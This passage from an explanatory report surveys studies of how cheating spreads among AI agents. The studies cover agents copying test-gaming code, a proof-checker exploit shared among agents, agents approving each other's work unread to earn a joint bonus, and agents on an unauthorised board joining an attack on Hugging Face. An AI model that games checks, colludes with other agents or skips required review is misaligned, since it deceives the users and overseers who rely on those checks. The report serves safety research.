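The bad example also carried over to a second problem, whose record was empty. Among Vaid's agents, 70 per cent of those whose first record showed an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this gap disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

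Most agents that saw a colleague cheat on the first problem also cheated on it themselves. When they cheated on the second problem, they may have been repeating their own behaviour rather than still following their colleague. Vaid found that agents can copy cheating they believe is their own. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when the record presented it as a colleague's. The trait changes that Chang and colleagues measured after play may also have come from the agents' own earlier moves, which they could still see.

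Shared files can carry a cheat to a new task without any conversation. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained two small models to cheat on coding tests, then showed their code to other models as examples from earlier tasks. One model's cheat resembled ordinary testing code, while the other's looked out of place. The percentages of new submissions that contained a cheat were:

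| Model that saw the examples | Ordinary-looking cheat, 3 examples | Ordinary-looking cheat, 10 examples | Out-of-place cheat, 3 examples | Out-of-place cheat, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

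In the comparison groups, the examples came from models that had gone through only one of the two training stages that produced the cheaters, and these examples led to almost no cheating. The payoffs are the same as in Vaid's experiments, since each agent passes or fails on its own and the cheating harms the user.

The models rank differently in the two studies. In Vaid's study, the OpenAI models copied readily and the one Claude model never did, whereas in this one two Claude models copied and GPT-5.5 almost never did. The studies used different versions of the models and different kinds of cheat, so neither ranking shows that one developer's models resist bad examples in general. Low copying can also mean that a model failed to understand the cheat, but that is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

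Cheating also spread through written plans. When a model trained to cheat wrote the plan and Llama 3.3 70B had one attempt at writing the code, 16 per cent of the problems ended in a cheat, compared with none when the planner had not learned to cheat. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the code, the figures were 0.2 per cent and none.

### How failing honest work helps cheating to grow

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and no submission was labelled as accepted. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code.

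On one problem, cheating among the ordinary agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

These figures don't show how much the planted cheater contributed, because every network had one. In the first round, 11 per cent of the ordinary agents cheated, or about 21 in each network. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of those 21 were not copying it.

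The agents may have been reacting to honest colleagues' failures. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail the faulty test, while none of the agents shown an empty record did. An agent that sees honest work fail repeatedly has reason to conclude that only cheating will pass, even if nobody has cheated yet.

The spread of cheating also depended on the problem. Judging by the published counts, four of the 12 networks worked on a different problem, and all 3,055 submissions in those networks followed the rule despite the planted cheater. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

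Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues derive a condition for cheating to grow when agents learn from one another's successful code. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from earlier agents, and a small share x of all passing submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent that sees exactly one cheat produces a cheat that passes, and u₀ the probability that an agent that sees none succeeds honestly. Among the next set of passing submissions, the share of cheats is roughly

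(kθ₁ / u₀) × x.

Cheating grows from a small start if kθ₁ / u₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, suppose agents see five submissions and θ₁ is 0.1. On easy tasks, where honest attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, the factor is about 0.6, so a cheating share of 1 per cent falls to about 0.24 per cent after three exchanges. On hard tasks, where they succeed 30 per cent of the time, the factor is about 1.7, and the share rises to about 4.6 per cent. Agents are equally ready to copy in both cases, but on easy tasks there are more honest successes, so cheats make up a smaller share of the submissions agents see.

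The formula assumes that agents never cheat unless they have seen a cheat, which wasn't true of Vaid's agents. It also treats how readily agents copy a cheat as fixed, but an agent that sees more honest code may pay less attention to a single cheat, so showing agents more examples does not necessarily make cheating spread faster.

The experiments broadly fit the formula. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues passed code along chains of agents, with a model trained to cheat present only at the start. Across all tasks, honest successes diluted the cheats. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains one cheat became more common. Later agents in those chains also saw more persuasive comments justifying that cheat than the first agents had.

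A similar pattern appeared when one agent combined four colleagues' solutions into a final answer. The trained cheater's cheats often ended up in that answer with some models if no honest solution had passed, but almost never did if one had.

### Competition for the same problems

Cheating can also spread because it takes work away from honest agents. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems and an automatic proof checker to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Kumari (2026) explains in a press report on the study, *Can AI agents police each other?*, that the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. The agents' instructions forbade cheating.

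Suppose an agent values solving a problem at 1 point. Honest work succeeds 60 per cent of the time and cheating 90 per cent, but the agent minds breaking the rule as much as losing 0.4 points. If nobody else cheats, honest work is worth 0.6 and cheating 0.5. If cheaters claim half of the problems before an honest proof is ready, honest work is worth only 0.3. Cheating is still worth about 0.5 because it takes so little time, so it becomes the better choice. Each additional cheater makes honest work less rewarding, unlike in Vaid's task.

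The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a weakness in the checker. Over about 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it spread through private messages and through the library, which automatically published accepted proofs. Agents then claimed the remaining 34 problems by cheating. According to Kumari, some agents first tried to compete honestly but switched to cheating after seeing that the checker accepted cheats.

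About 9 per cent of the agents exploited the weakness, and another 5 per cent joined in after first following the rules. Twenty-four per cent objected, and 62 per cent never became aware of the problem. If these groups don't overlap, 38 per cent of the agents knew about the cheating, and more of them objected than took part.

Agents raised objections through the same channels that had spread the cheat. One agent found the suspicious proofs in the library after losing a hard problem, warned others privately and stopped working. Another confirmed the weakness, posted a warning on the public board and filed a report. Other agents then began to check submissions more closely and proposed fixes to the checker, but they could not remove false proofs or reopen problems. The checker had already accepted the cheat by the time anyone objected, and Vaid found that warnings were least effective at that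 stage.

Kumari describes one simulation with no comparison run, so these numbers don't measure spread in the sense used here. The 5 per cent that changed course are the clearest sign of influence, though some might have found the weakness themselves as the remaining problems became harder. Further runs could hide the library, or let several agents receive credit for the same problem. If cheating spread just as far with shared credit, competition would not be the cause.

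A system can create similar competition by assigning more work to agents that pass more tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues had a coordinating agent choose among four coders using their past results and cost. Several coordinating models chose a trained cheater more often than the same underlying model without that training. The honest coders lost assignments even though none had changed its behaviour.

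Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that in July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. However, there was no controlled comparison without the board, and Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

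### A joint bonus for approving work

Two agents that are meant to check each other may both gain by skipping the check. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang) tested pairs of agents over series of ten tasks. The figures here are second-hand, from *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

After each task, the agents judged each other's work, and every correct verdict earned the pair a joint bonus. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and an agent could send at most 1,000 per turn, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Since 85 to 94 per cent of the work was correct, most of those rejections were wrong and earned no bonus.

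One agent's message suggests that two correct verdicts earned 20 points. If each earned 10 and the work was right 90 per cent of the time, approving it unread earned the pair 9 points on average, while rejecting it unread earned 1. The 8-point gain from approving is the same whatever the other agent does. Breaking the rule helps both agents, so there is no social dilemma within the pair, but the operator loses the protection that the check was supposed to provide.

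Collusion appeared in 94 per cent of the series across ten models, and both agents broke the rule in 66 per cent of all rounds. How it began varied by model. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents openly agreed to approve each other's work in 90 per cent of cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common pattern (62.5 per cent) was for one agent to break the rule first and the other to follow after seeing the bonus. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually (68 per cent) began to break the rule without discussing it. Only the pattern in which one agent follows the other resembles spread between agents, and even there the second agent may have been responding to the bonus rather than to its partner.

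The researchers then changed the reward so that agents earned points for approving work, whether or not it was correct, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion rate fell from 72 per cent to zero. Agents that cared only about points should have colluded at least as often as before, because approval now earned points even more reliably. Rzeczpospolita's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as a way to reach accurate verdicts. If so, rewarding the right outcome can encourage agents to ignore the required procedure, while an obviously bad incentive may make them more cautious. This result covers only one model, and the new reward may also have made the test easier to recognise.

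Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion, but it removed an agent's memory of both its partner's violations and its own lost bonuses, so the result doesn't show which of the two had mattered. Experimenters could separate the two by pairing each agent with a scripted partner that always follows the rule, or with one that always approves, while showing the agent the same rewards in both cases.

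### How many colluders success requires

*Alignment Tipping Process* gives the clearest evidence that payoffs can determine whether a behaviour spreads. In each of three rounds, eight agents running on Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude. If enough of them colluded, every agent's capital grew by 20 per cent, whether or not it had colluded. If too few did, the colluders lost 20 per cent of their capital and the others kept what they had. After each round, the agents saw one another's choices and the result.

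As in the threshold games described earlier, an agent's choice depends on how many others it expects to join. Here, colluding makes a difference only if the agent completes the required number, in which case it gains 20 per cent, or if the group still falls short, in which case it loses 20 per cent. Colluding therefore pays if the first case is more likely than the second. The middle column shows how likely each of the other seven must be to join, assuming that they choose independently:

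| Colluders needed | Colluding pays if each of the others joins with a probability above | Collusion over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 per cent | rose |
| 4 | 46 per cent | rose |
| 6 | 72 per cent | fell |
| 8 | 91 per cent | fell |

When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged more agents to join. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. The size of the rewards mattered less, which also fits the calculation. With six colluders needed, making the possible gain four times the possible loss lowers the required probability from 72 to 52 per cent. Reducing the number needed from six to two lowers it to 12.5 per cent. In the experiment, collusion among the untrained agents rose in the six-colluder game only with that highest reward.

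Training the agents not to collude helped at first. When collusion required four agents, 76.8 per cent of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1 per cent after one kind of training and 35.7 per cent after another. At the lowest rate, a group of eight agents choosing independently would still have about a 31 per cent chance of containing at least four colluders in a single round. In one trained group, collusion spread from five agents in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third. The percentages match whole numbers of agents out of 56, which would be one group of eight in each of the seven versions of the game, so chance could have affected them considerably.

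The term "collusion" also overstates what these agents did. In the published example, the agents are prompted to invest in a shared pool, success benefits the whole group, and nobody outside the group is harmed. The behaviour was misaligned only in that the training had discouraged it.
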